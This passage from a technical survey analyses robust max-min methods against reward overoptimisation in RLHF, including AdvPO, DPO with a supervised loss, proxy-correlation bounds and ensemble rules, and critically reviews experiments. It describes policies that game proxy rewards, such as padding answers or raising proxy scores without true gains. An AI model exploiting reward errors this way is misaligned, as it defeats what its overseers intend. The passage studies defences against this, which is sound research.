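be the difference between the policy's average features and the reference's. The gain under weights $\theta$ is $\theta^\top u(\pi)$. Take the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues, $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{S} \le f$ with $S = \Sigma + \lambda I$, and write $\theta = \hat\theta + v$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

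$$v^\top u \;\ge\; -\|v\|_{S}\,\|u\|_{S^{-1}} \;\ge\; -f\,\|u\|_{S^{-1}},$$

and the choice $v = -f\,S^{-1}u / \|u\|_{S^{-1}}$ attains this bound. The worst gain is therefore

$$\min_{\theta} \theta^\top u(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u(\pi) - f\,\|u(\pi)\|_{S^{-1}},$$

which is the fitted gain minus a penalty for moving in directions that the comparisons measure poorly. The penalty is zero when the policy has the same average features as the reference. The formula is concave in the policy's probabilities, so there are no false peaks when the policy can take any distribution.

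In the running example, the ellipsoid gave A's advantage as $0.80 \pm 0.43$, and C's interval was five times as wide. A policy that answers C with probability $q$ and A otherwise has a worst gain of

$$0.80(1-q) + 1.10q - 0.43\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + 25q^2}.$$

The maximum is about 0.39, at $q$ of about 6%. The likelihood-based set gave nearly the same answer.

### Applying the formula to a reward model

Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to their ellipsoid around a reward model's last-layer weights, using the model's learned features as $\phi$. Each round of their algorithm, AdvPO, has three steps.

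1. Sample responses from the current policy, average their features, and subtract the average features of the reference responses. This gives an estimate of $u$.
2. Shift the last-layer weights to the worst point in the ellipsoid, $\hat\theta - b\,S^{-1}u/\|u\|_{S^{-1}}$, where $b$ is the radius and their own matrix takes the place of $S$.
3. Score the responses with the shifted weights and update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty.

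The third step treats the shifted weights as fixed, although they depend on the policy. The gradient is still correct because the weights already minimise the gain, so the change in them caused by a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the gain. The method takes little compute because the developer inverts the matrix only once, before training starts.

The estimate of $u$ comes from a sample, and sampling noise tends to make its norm too large. If the policy matched the reference exactly, the true penalty would be zero but the estimated one would not. This error is cautious because it overstates the penalty, and larger samples reduce it.

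Zhang and colleagues choose the radius by trying four values of $b^2$ (1, 5, 10 and 15) and keeping the one that stabilises the measured uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. This is a weaker point, because a set with a radius chosen this way has no known probability of containing the true weights.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their joint penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties for each response's uncertainty, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. With 6% C in the running example, the joint penalty is 0.43, while separate penalties would average 0.53.

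The difference can be much greater when departures from the reference cancel. Suppose only the weight on length is uncertain, and a policy writes longer answers than the reference on half the prompts and answers shorter by the same amount on the other half. The average length is unchanged, so the joint penalty is zero. This is correct because the guarantee concerns only the average reward over prompts.

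### Turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty

For reward functions that are not linear, Zhan and colleagues suggest a Lagrangian method. Instead of confining the adversary to the reward set, it charges the adversary for reward functions that fit the data badly:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r}\; g(\pi; r) - \nu\,\ell(r),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices and the multiplier $\nu$ sets the price of a bad fit. The policy and the reward model then take turns.

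- The reward model lowers the reward of a trajectory sampled from the policy, raises the reward of one sampled from the reference, and improves its fit to a recorded comparison.
- The policy makes trajectories that the current reward model scores highly more probable.

The printed gradients contain two small errors that affect implementation. The policy gradient should use the logarithm of the action probabilities, and the term for a single sampled comparison should be multiplied by $N$ to estimate the whole sum.

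A fixed multiplier is not equivalent to a fixed slackness. Consider the policy "always A" with "always B" as the reference. The adversary lowers A's advantage $\Delta$ until the next small reduction costs as much as it gains, which happens when

$$\nu\,\big(69 - 100\,\sigma(\Delta)\big) = 1.$$

With $\nu = 0.104$, the solution is $\Delta = 0.38$, the same as with a slackness of 2. But only four comparisons involve C, and lowering C's advantage by one unit reduces the log-likelihood by at most 3. The penalty at this multiplier is therefore at most 0.31 for each unit the adversary gains, so the adversary lowers C's reward as far as the reward class allows. The multiplier would have to be 0.52 for the adversary to stop at −1.00, the lower end of C's interval.

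Developers can adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the reward model falls outside the set and lowering it otherwise. Any multiplier also gives a valid lower bound on the worst gain:

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} g(\pi; r) \;\ge\; \min_r \Big\{ g(\pi; r) + \nu\big(\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r)\big) \Big\} - \nu\zeta.$$

The bound holds because no reward function in the set has a log-likelihood more than $\zeta$ below the best fit. For "always A", the bound is 0.38 when the multiplier $\nu$ is 0.104 and −0.28 when it is 0.52, so with a poorly chosen multiplier the bound can fail to show a guarantee that the policy does provide.

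The bound also requires an exact inner minimum, which gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find. Alternating updates may not converge either. When the robust policy mixes A and C, the policy being trained can shift towards whichever response currently scores higher, then shift back when the adversary lowers that response's reward.

### From the max-min problem to a supervised loss

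Adding a KL penalty removes the need to alternate. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that the problem then becomes a single training loss for the policy. With $L(r) = -\ell(r)$, the penalised problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r}\; g(\pi; r) + \nu L(r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The objective is convex in the reward function and concave in the policy. If the reward class is convex and some technical conditions hold, then by a minimax theorem we can exchange the maximum over policies and the minimum over reward functions without changing the value.

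**Solve for the policy.** For a fixed reward function, the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is then $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)]$, which leaves

$$\min_r\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] + \nu L(r).$$

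**Write the reward in terms of the policy.** Rearranging the formula for $\pi_r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_r(x).$$

If the reference covers the same prompts as the policy, substituting this into the reference term cancels $Z_r$. It also cancels in $L$, because each comparison involves two responses to one prompt. Apart from a constant, the problem is now

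$$\min_{\pi}\; \nu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. The second is the usual supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate samples from the reference distribution, the baseline subtracted in the max-min problem. If the starting policy $\pi_0$ is both reference and anchor, the second term equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. The usual penalty has the arguments reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$.

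Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses and one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero, so a policy that gives the bad third response half the time can still minimise it. Adding a supervised loss on $a$ selects the policy that always gives $a$.

The same happens in the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, a uniform anchor and "always B" as the reference. The policy trained with DPO alone answers A 33% of the time, B 7% and C 60%. Adding the supervised loss with $\nu = 0.2$ changes these shares to 64%, 17% and 19%. The adversary lowers C's advantage over B from 1.10 to 0.05, but A's advantage over B only from 0.80 to 0.65. Over the box of intervals, the worst gain rises from −0.48 to 0.05.

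The example also shows that the ordinary KL penalty isn't enough, because DPO already includes one. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves more generally that, for DPO and some related methods, staying close to the initial model does not provide enough pessimism when the data cover some responses poorly. Liu, Lu and colleagues explain that changing the KL weight in DPO only rescales the gradient from each comparison, while the supervised term can change its direction.

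The penalised problem keeps a weaker form of the safe-improvement guarantee. If the reference and the anchor are the same policy, that policy scores zero in the max-min problem once we measure the likelihood penalty from the best fit. The solution $\hat\pi$ therefore scores at least zero, and so

$$g(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \nu\big(\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r^*)\big).$$

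The loss relative to the reference is at most $\nu$ times the gap in fit between the true reward and the best-fitting reward. If the true reward is in the likelihood-based set, this is at most $\nu\zeta$. Liu, Lu and colleagues also prove a comparator guarantee for the exact max-min solution, with a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Neither result covers a neural network that does not reach the optimum in training.

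A developer could also first train a pessimistic reward model and then optimise a policy against it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this and drops the KL penalty from the second stage. In theory, a worst-case reward function alone does not determine the robust policy. For the joint likelihood-based set in the running example, the worst-case reward function gives A and C the same reward, 0.40 above B's. A policy that maximises this reward could always answer C, whose worst gain is −1.00. A KL penalty makes the best policy unique.

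### Reward functions that correlate with a proxy

Some methods define the reward set without using comparisons directly. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) start from a proxy reward, such as a hand-written score, and assume that it has a known correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the worst case over all reward functions that meet this assumption:

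$$\mathcal{R}_\rho = \Big\{ r : \;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r] = m, \;\; \mathrm{sd}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}(r) = s, \;\; \mathrm{corr}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}(r, P) = \rho \Big\}.$$

Here $P$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Their paper assigns rewards to single state-action pairs, and its distributions describe how often a policy visits each pair. For a language model that answers once, whole responses can replace those pairs.

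The worst case has a closed form. Every reward function in the set equals

$$r = m + s\big(\rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W\big),$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference and is uncorrelated with $P$. The adversary can choose only $W$. Let $p = \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ be the policy's proxy gain, and let

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big)^2\Big]$$

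be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The part of this move that follows the proxy accounts for $p^2$ of the total. The adversary can exploit only the rest, so the worst gain is

$$s\Big(\rho\,p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}\Big).$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng state this in Theorem 1 as a lower bound on the true gain over the reference. They leave out $s$, so the bound is in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar penalty but do not subtract $p^2$ from the divergence.

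Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and the proxy gain is 2. If $\chi^2 = 5$, the bound is $0.8 - 0.917 \times 1 = -0.12$, so the policy could be worse than the reference. If the policy reaches the same proxy gain with $\chi^2 = 4.5$, the bound is +0.15. The bound is positive when

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The left-hand side is at most 1, and with a correlation of 0.4 it must exceed 0.917, so almost all of the policy's departure from the reference has to go towards raising the proxy.

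Policies trained with a KL penalty usually fail this test. If the proxy is normally distributed under the reference, a KL-penalised policy with a proxy gain of 2 has $\chi^2 = e^4 - 1 \approx 54$, which gives a bound of −5.7. The bound is positive only for proxy gains below about 0.58. A chi-squared penalty discourages large increases in the probability of rare responses much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

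The developer has to assume a value for the correlation $\rho$. If the proxy gain is positive, the bound rises with $\rho$, so it is enough to choose a value that the true correlation is unlikely to fall below. The policy must also avoid anything that the reference policy never does, since the correlation does not constrain the rewards for such behaviour. For a language model, the probability ratio for any given response is easy to compute, but the average of its square is hard to estimate because a few rare responses can dominate it.

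Liu, Sun and Zheng also describe a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The developer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects.

### Ensembles and the entropic formula

Developers who use an ensemble often combine its scores one response at a time. They may take the mean of the scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For $K$ reward models, it is

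$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log\Big( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k(x,y)/\beta} \Big).$$

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by reweighting the models when a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights is added to the weighted average score. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the formula approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

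Suppose four models score a response at 3 and a fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.54 and the normal approximation gives 0.92. With $\beta = 0.3$, the formula gives −0.52, but the approximation gives −2.07, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. Even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of 71% with five models. They also set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, although they acknowledge that the two have different roles.

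All these rules except the mean differ from the robust method, which picks one reward function and applies it to every response. A minimum taken response by response lets the adversary switch reward functions between responses. In the earlier example of medical and legal answers, making both changes gains 0.75 under either reward function, although each function values a different one of the changes at −0.5. The response-by-response minimum gives each change −0.5, so the policy makes neither, even though no reward function in the set rates both as harmful.

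The minimum and the variance also depend on the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Suppose model 1 scores A at 1.0 and C at 1.5, model 2 scores A at 0.8 and C at −1.0, and both score B at 0. The minimum is 0.8 for A and −1.0 for C, so the minimum rule favours A. Adding 10 to every score from model 2 changes none of its predicted choices, but the minimum becomes 1.0 for A and 1.5 for C. The rule now favours C, and model 2's low score for C no longer has any effect. The variance rises from 0.01 to 24.0 for A and from 1.56 to 14.1 for C, so the models appear to agree more about C than about A, even though they still disagree about whether C is better than B. The mean rule avoids this problem because the constant raises every response's mean equally.

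The reward models can be aligned by subtracting from each model's scores its average score for a shared set of reference responses to the same prompt. This removes any constant that varies between prompts, which the normalisation used by Tu and colleagues does not.

If each prompt has a single reference response, that response has an aligned score of zero in every model. A policy that maximises the minimum of the aligned scores then does at least as well as the reference, provided the true reward is a weighted average of the models. This guarantee can fail when prompts have several reference responses. Suppose the reference is half A and half B, and A scores 0.4 higher than B in one model but 0.4 lower in another. Both responses have a minimum aligned score of −0.2, so the rule ranks the reference and "always A" equally. But "always A" does 0.2 worse than the reference if the second model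 is right.

A developer can avoid both problems by computing each model's average gain over a large batch and training against the model with the lowest gain. This applies the robust criterion directly to the ensemble, but the developer still has to run every model.

### An interval for each response

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, also treat responses separately, but they use one fitted reward with an interval of half-width $w(x,y)$ around each response's value. The worst reward is then always $\hat r - w$, whatever the policy does, so the solution follows from the nominal KL-penalised policy by reweighting:

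$$\pi_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{nom}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Computing the robust policy requires no retraining. The half-widths are derived from a graph in which each response is a point and the strength of the link between two responses is the number of times they were compared.

They fix the arbitrary constant by making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero, which makes the uniform distribution an implicit reference. For the same ellipsoid in the running example, the half-widths are 0.77 for A, 0.73 for B and 1.44 for C, and the lowest rewards are −0.60, −1.36 and −0.97. C ranks above B by lowest reward, although C could be more than a unit worse than B. The convention has spread some of the uncertainty about C onto A and B. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform anchor, the method reduces C's share from 60% to 28%.

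### What each approximation preserves

The table assumes that the optimisation succeeds, which is hardest to check for the methods that train neural networks.

| Method | Reward set | Where the reference enters | What remains of the guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Linear inequalities over listed trajectories | Explicit subtraction | Both, if the set contains the true reward |
| Ellipsoid formula | Ellipsoid around the weights of known features | Subtraction of average features | Both, if the ellipsoid contains the true weights |
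| AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Ellipsoid around last-layer weights, with a tuned radius | Average features of reference responses | Exact worst case over the ellipsoid, but no known probability that it covers the true reward |
| Lagrangian method (Zhan and colleagues) | All rewards in the class, with a penalty for poor fit | Explicit subtraction in the reward model's objective | A valid lower bound on the gain, after subtracting $\nu\zeta$ |
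| DPO plus supervised loss (Liu, Lu and colleagues) | The same, for a convex class | Text that the model imitates | Safe improvement to within $\nu\zeta$ if reference and anchor coincide, and a comparator bound |
| Correlated proxy (Liu, Sun and Zheng) | Rewards with correlation $\rho$ to the proxy | Distribution that defines the mean and correlation | Safe improvement if the assumed correlation is not too high, but no bound that shrinks with more comparisons |
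| Minimum for each response | Ensemble members, with switching between responses | Alignment of the models' scores | Safe improvement with one reference response per prompt, if the true reward is a weighted average of the members |
| Interval for each response (Ahmed and colleagues) | Separate intervals around a fitted reward | Implicit uniform distribution | A lower bound on expected reward, but no safe improvement |

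## What experiments have found

The guarantees in the last table depend on whether training finds the robust policy and whether the true reward is in the set. Researchers can check both only if they can measure the true reward, so most studies treat a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward.

### One simulated judge

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, this "gold" model usually both labels the comparisons and scores the trained policy, so the labels and scores reflect a single set of preferences. A high gold score means that the policy copes well with the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, but it doesn't show how the policy treats many users who disagree with each other. This is true even when a paper's theory is about such users. For example, Wang and colleagues define the true reward as an average over a population of users, but measure it with one reward model trained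 on one public dataset of human comparisons.

The gold model's scores can also differ from people's actual preferences. If it overrates long answers and the proxy has learned to do the same, a policy that pads its answers will score higher on both.

The gold model's labels are also less noisy than people's. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, it labelled 20,000 pairs, and the response with the higher gold score always won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who values A 0.80 above B picks A 69% of the time. The gold model picks A every time, whether the difference is 0.80 or 0.01, so its labels show which response is better but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe such labels, and a radius in Bradley-Terry units no longer has its usual meaning.

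### Regret against worst value

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) to answer the opening messages of conversations from the same public dataset. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model, and the gold model was a larger one of the same family. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's largest improvement in gold score over the initial model on 512 held-out prompts, and the proxy's estimate of the improvement at the same point in training. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that maximise the proxy, so they produce nominal policies.

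| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO (penalises unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM (information-based penalty) | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Worst value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

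Both regret versions add a bonus to the proxy reward of high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. The hard version gives the whole bonus to one sampled response. The soft version spreads it across responses, and its budget grows as the policy moves away from the initial model.

The soft version leads GRPO by 0.16 in gold score. If gold scores were in Bradley-Terry units and every response were better by that much, a reader would choose the soft version's response over GRPO's 54% of the time. The plots show the spread across seeds but the table does not, so it is hard to say how much of this lead is luck.

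The low score of worst-value training, 0.79, must partly reflect its tuning. With a budget of zero, the method is the same as GRPO, which scored 1.27, so a developer who tried several budgets, including zero, would not have ended up at 0.79. Wang and colleagues describe a grid search over at least 35 settings for the regret method, but only a fixed budget for worst value. They gave both methods the same budget information, which was not quite fair. By their theorem, worst-value optimisation hedges at least as much as regret optimisation at any given budget, so it probably needs a smaller one.

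The hard version of regret is the closer comparison with worst value, since it also seems to use a fixed budget. It scores 0.38 higher than worst value but lower than both nominal methods, so only the soft version's result favours regret over nominal training.

There is a further puzzle about that version. For each prompt the algorithm samples $G = 16$ responses, and the bonus for the $k$-th is

$$\delta\, G\, w_k\, p_k, \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{p_k}\, e^{(\hat r_k - \delta p_k)/\tau},$$

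where $p_k$ is the response's share of the group's total probability, the weights $w_k$ sum to 1, and $\tau$ is a smoothing constant. Take $\delta = 40$ and $\tau = 2$, the values of the fixed-budget soft version, and suppose all 16 responses have the same proxy score. If they are equally likely, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If one of them is a thousand times less likely than the others, it takes nearly all the weight, and no response gets a bonus above 0.05. Whole responses often differ in probability by much more than that. A response of 100 tokens is a thousand times less likely than another if each of its tokens is about 7% less likely. So if the code follows the printed formula, the soft version may often be close to plain GRPO, and its lead would need some other explanation.

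Besides providing the final scores, the gold model labelled the proxy's training data, helped to set the initial budget and guided the choice of settings, though it never entered a policy update. Reporting the peak score also assumes that every method stops at the best moment, which a developer could not identify without a gold model.

Wang and colleagues' main results use a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. They repeated the experiment with a worse proxy (73.6%) and a better one (95.2%). With the best proxy, the methods had similar gold scores, as one would expect if robustness matters only when the fitted reward has errors that optimisation can exploit.

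### Five tasks with correlated proxies

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their max-min method on five tasks, with five seeds each. In four of the tasks, the true reward is a written formula, which avoids the errors of a gold model, but there is still only one true reward function per task.

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- In pandemic management, the proxy leaves out the political cost of a policy.
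- In glucose control, the proxy is the patient's expected cost, and the true reward depends on blood glucose.
- In a small grid world, the robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy adds a bonus for standing at the sprinkler.
- In the language task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion is the truth.

The main baseline is occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalises distance from the reference policy. The first three columns of numbers in the table show average true reward in each task's own units. The last two show worst-case scores, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.

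| Task | Reference | Occupancy-regularised | Max-min | Worst case, occupancy-regularised | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

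The max-min policy has a better worst-case score than the baseline in every task. Its true reward is higher in two tasks but lower in traffic, tomatoes and language, where it achieves between 65% and 75% of the baseline's improvement over the reference. The baseline had some advantage on true reward, because its usual tuning picks the setting with the best true reward, while Liu, Sun and Zheng say they picked theirs by worst-case score.

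Some of the improvement comes from better estimation, not from the max-min criterion. Both methods train a network to estimate the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state-action pair. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original baseline trained this network too little, so they added a version with full training. In glucose control, full training alone raised the worst-case score from −27.5 to −8.8, and the max-min criterion raised it to −1.7. In the tomato task, the fully trained baseline scored −1.09, better than the max-min policy.

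### Pairs that the reference never visits

The worst-case scores in the table are the default scores, which exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The assumed correlation does not constrain rewards on those pairs, so a policy that visits them even once in a million steps has a worst case of minus infinity. Liu, Sun and Zheng report separately how often each policy visits them.

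In the traffic task, the original baseline spent 0.038% of its time on such pairs, and sampled trajectories of the max-min policy contained none. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the estimating network found no such pairs for any policy, but Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect it may have failed to detect them.

For the tomato task, they also give a score that puts the missing pairs back. If $R_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward for any pair, the scores are

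$$-1.37 + 0.0000101\,R_{\min} \ \text{(max-min)}, \qquad -1.09 + 0.0000309\,R_{\min} \ \text{(fully trained baseline)}.$$

The max-min policy visits unknown pairs a third as often as the baseline, so it has the better worst case if $R_{\min}$ is low enough. But $R_{\min}$ would have to be about 13,500 standard deviations below the average reward, which is hard to imagine when the reward is the number of watered tomatoes. With any higher minimum, the baseline has the better worst case.

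The scores on visited pairs are also less reliable than they look. The closed-form worst case in the section on computing the robust policy implies that raising the assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 would barely change a bad score for a fixed policy, because $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ falls only from 0.995 to 0.954. For the max-min policy in traffic, a score of −2,795 at 0.1 should become about −2,680 at 0.3, but the published score is −268. The most likely cause is error in the estimated divergence, which a few rare pairs can dominate. The table may still rank the policies correctly where the gaps are large, but I would not rely much on the size of those gaps.

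Liu, Sun and Zheng also ran a test that doesn't use the closed form. They kept the trained policies fixed, drew 1,000 reward functions at each correlation level in the traffic and pandemic tasks, and compared average returns. The max-min policy had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of levels. However, they did not fix the sampled rewards' average under the reference policy, so that policy's score varies too. Part of the measured spread therefore comes from an arbitrary constant in each reward function, which subtracting the reference policy's score would remove.

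### Ensembles do worse in newer tests

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a gold reward model and added 25% label noise. Combining several proxies' scores cautiously almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling and raised the gold score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results, described in the section on building the set, were less encouraging because policies still found errors that all the ensemble's members shared.

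The 2026 experiments are even less favourable. In Wang and colleagues' table, both ensembles score below ordinary training on a single proxy. But the ensembles consisted of five small encoder models, while the single proxy was a better model with 184 million parameters. The comparison shows that five weak reward models can be worse than one good one, which is useful to know when memory is limited, but it doesn't test an ensemble of five good ones. Wang and colleagues also standardised each member's scores before combining them, which can hide real disagreement about the size of a difference.

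In the language task of Liu, Sun and Zheng, the ensemble raised the proxy score the most, from −0.29 to −0.17, but the true score the least, from 15.97 to 16.12. The max-min policy reached a lower proxy score, −0.21, but a higher true score, 16.32. A rising proxy score with little true improvement is a common sign that a policy is exploiting errors in the proxy.

A method's rank can also depend on who tests it. InfoRM came second to last in Wang and colleagues' test. Miao and colleagues, who developed it, report consistent gains over a standard reward model when GPT-4 compares the trained policy's answers with those of the supervised starting policy. The two groups used different judges and also implemented the method differently. Miao and colleagues trained the reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, while Wang and colleagues kept their proxy and subtracted a small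 penalty computed by an auxiliary model.

### A test of the subtracted reference

AdvPO is the closest of these language-model methods to the robust policy, since it maximises a worst-case gain over reference responses. Zhang and colleagues first checked its uncertainty measure in an artificial setting with known true rewards, and found that it tracked the gap between proxy and true rewards.

Their comparisons of trained models, described in the section on choosing the reference, are mixed evidence for the criterion. AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank to 55% against 39% once ordinary training also used reference responses. This smaller lead is the better estimate of what taking a worst case adds, because both methods then used reference responses. The judgements also reflect real users' preferences better than a gold score does, because some came from human labellers. But a win rate against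 another method doesn't show whether the policy is, on average, at least as good as its own reference, as the theory promises.

### The worst-off group

Experiments on groups use other measures, such as win rate. Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on simulated user groups of unequal size, using GPT-2 for film reviews and Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, for general instructions. They report that it improved the average win rate by more than 16% and the minority's by more than 33% compared with training on a single reward, with no loss for the majority.

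So the worst-off group gained and the average user lost nothing. That is a good result, but it depends on the groups wanting compatible things. In the film-review test, one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. When groups want opposite things, helping one hurts the other. In the earlier example, 69 people value A at 1 and B at 0, and 31 have the opposite values. Moving from "always A" to an even mixture gains the minority 0.50 and loses the average user 0.19. If the majority loses nothing in an experiment, the experiment has probably not tested this kind of conflict.

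Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on real groups by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from five countries. It improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing groups compared with ordinary direct preference optimisation. Both measure how well the model predicts which answers a country's respondents prefer, not whether those people would value the text it writes. A national average can also hide as much disagreement as a global one.

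### Predictions that experiments have tested

The theory's most basic prediction is that an exact solution of the max-min problem has a worst-case score at least as high as the reference policy's. In the set-up of Liu, Sun and Zheng, the reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward function in the set once the common mean is subtracted, so an exact solution cannhave a worst-case score below zero. All five max-min policies had negative worst-case scores, from −0.10 to −268. By the method's own criterion, they were worse than the reference policy.

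Yet in all five tasks the policy earned a higher true reward than the reference policy. The method's bound could not have shown this in advance, so a cautious developer who relied on it would have rejected all five improvements.

Narrowing the set of rewards improved the worst-case guarantee. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu, Sun and Zheng also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features. Policies trained under this assumption had worst-case scores of 0.20 and 0.65, respectively, over the smaller set. These scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation instead used the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training.

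Tests of the radius went less well. The assumed correlation acts as the radius, since a lower correlation means a larger set. If it is no higher than the true correlation, an exact solution should never do worse than the reference, and lowering it further should only reduce the improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, only the policies trained at 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference's true reward of −1,004. At 0.1, the most cautious setting, the true reward was −1,428. In the pandemic task, policies trained at three of the nine levels beat the reference, and in the tomato task, policies trained at five levels did. Unless the true correlation in traffic is below 0.1, the failure at 0.1 comes from the optimisation, because in theory greater caution cannot cause it.

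This makes the choice of level harder, and more important than the theory suggests. In the tomato task, Liu, Sun and Zheng used 0.4, which gave the highest true reward of the nine levels but ranked seventh by the default worst-case score. Their stated rule would select 0.4 only if the penalty for visiting unknown pairs were very heavy, with $R_{\min}$ around −300 or lower.

Neither Liu, Sun and Zheng nor Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of coverage. Wang and colleagues' three proxies differ in overall accuracy, which is not the same as coverage. A direct test would keep the number of comparisons fixed and vary the share that involves responses like those of the target policy. When that share limits coverage, the comparator guarantee implies that raising it from 4% to 16% should roughly halve the bound on the shortfall.

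Because a gold model's scores are known, researchers can also count how often it falls inside the reward set and compare that frequency with the guaranteed probability, which is impossible with people. A single gold model can test the safe-improvement guarantee for only one user. To test it for many, researchers could use several gold models that score outputs differently, treat each as a user, and report every user's gain over the reference.

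## When a user's true reward lies outside the set

Developers should expect some users' true rewards to lie outside the set. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of the link between values and behaviour will ever be free of error, and the Bradley-Terry model is one of the simplest models of that link.

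### What remains of the guarantee

Both guarantees rely on the same step, which says that the robust policy's gain under the true reward $r^*$ is at least its smallest gain over the set. That step can fail if $r^*$ is not in the set. To see what remains, take any reward function $r$ that is in the set. The certified gain $V$ is at most $g(\hat\pi; r)$, so

$$g(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\ge\; V - \big[\, g(\hat\pi; r) - g(\hat\pi; r^*) \,\big].$$

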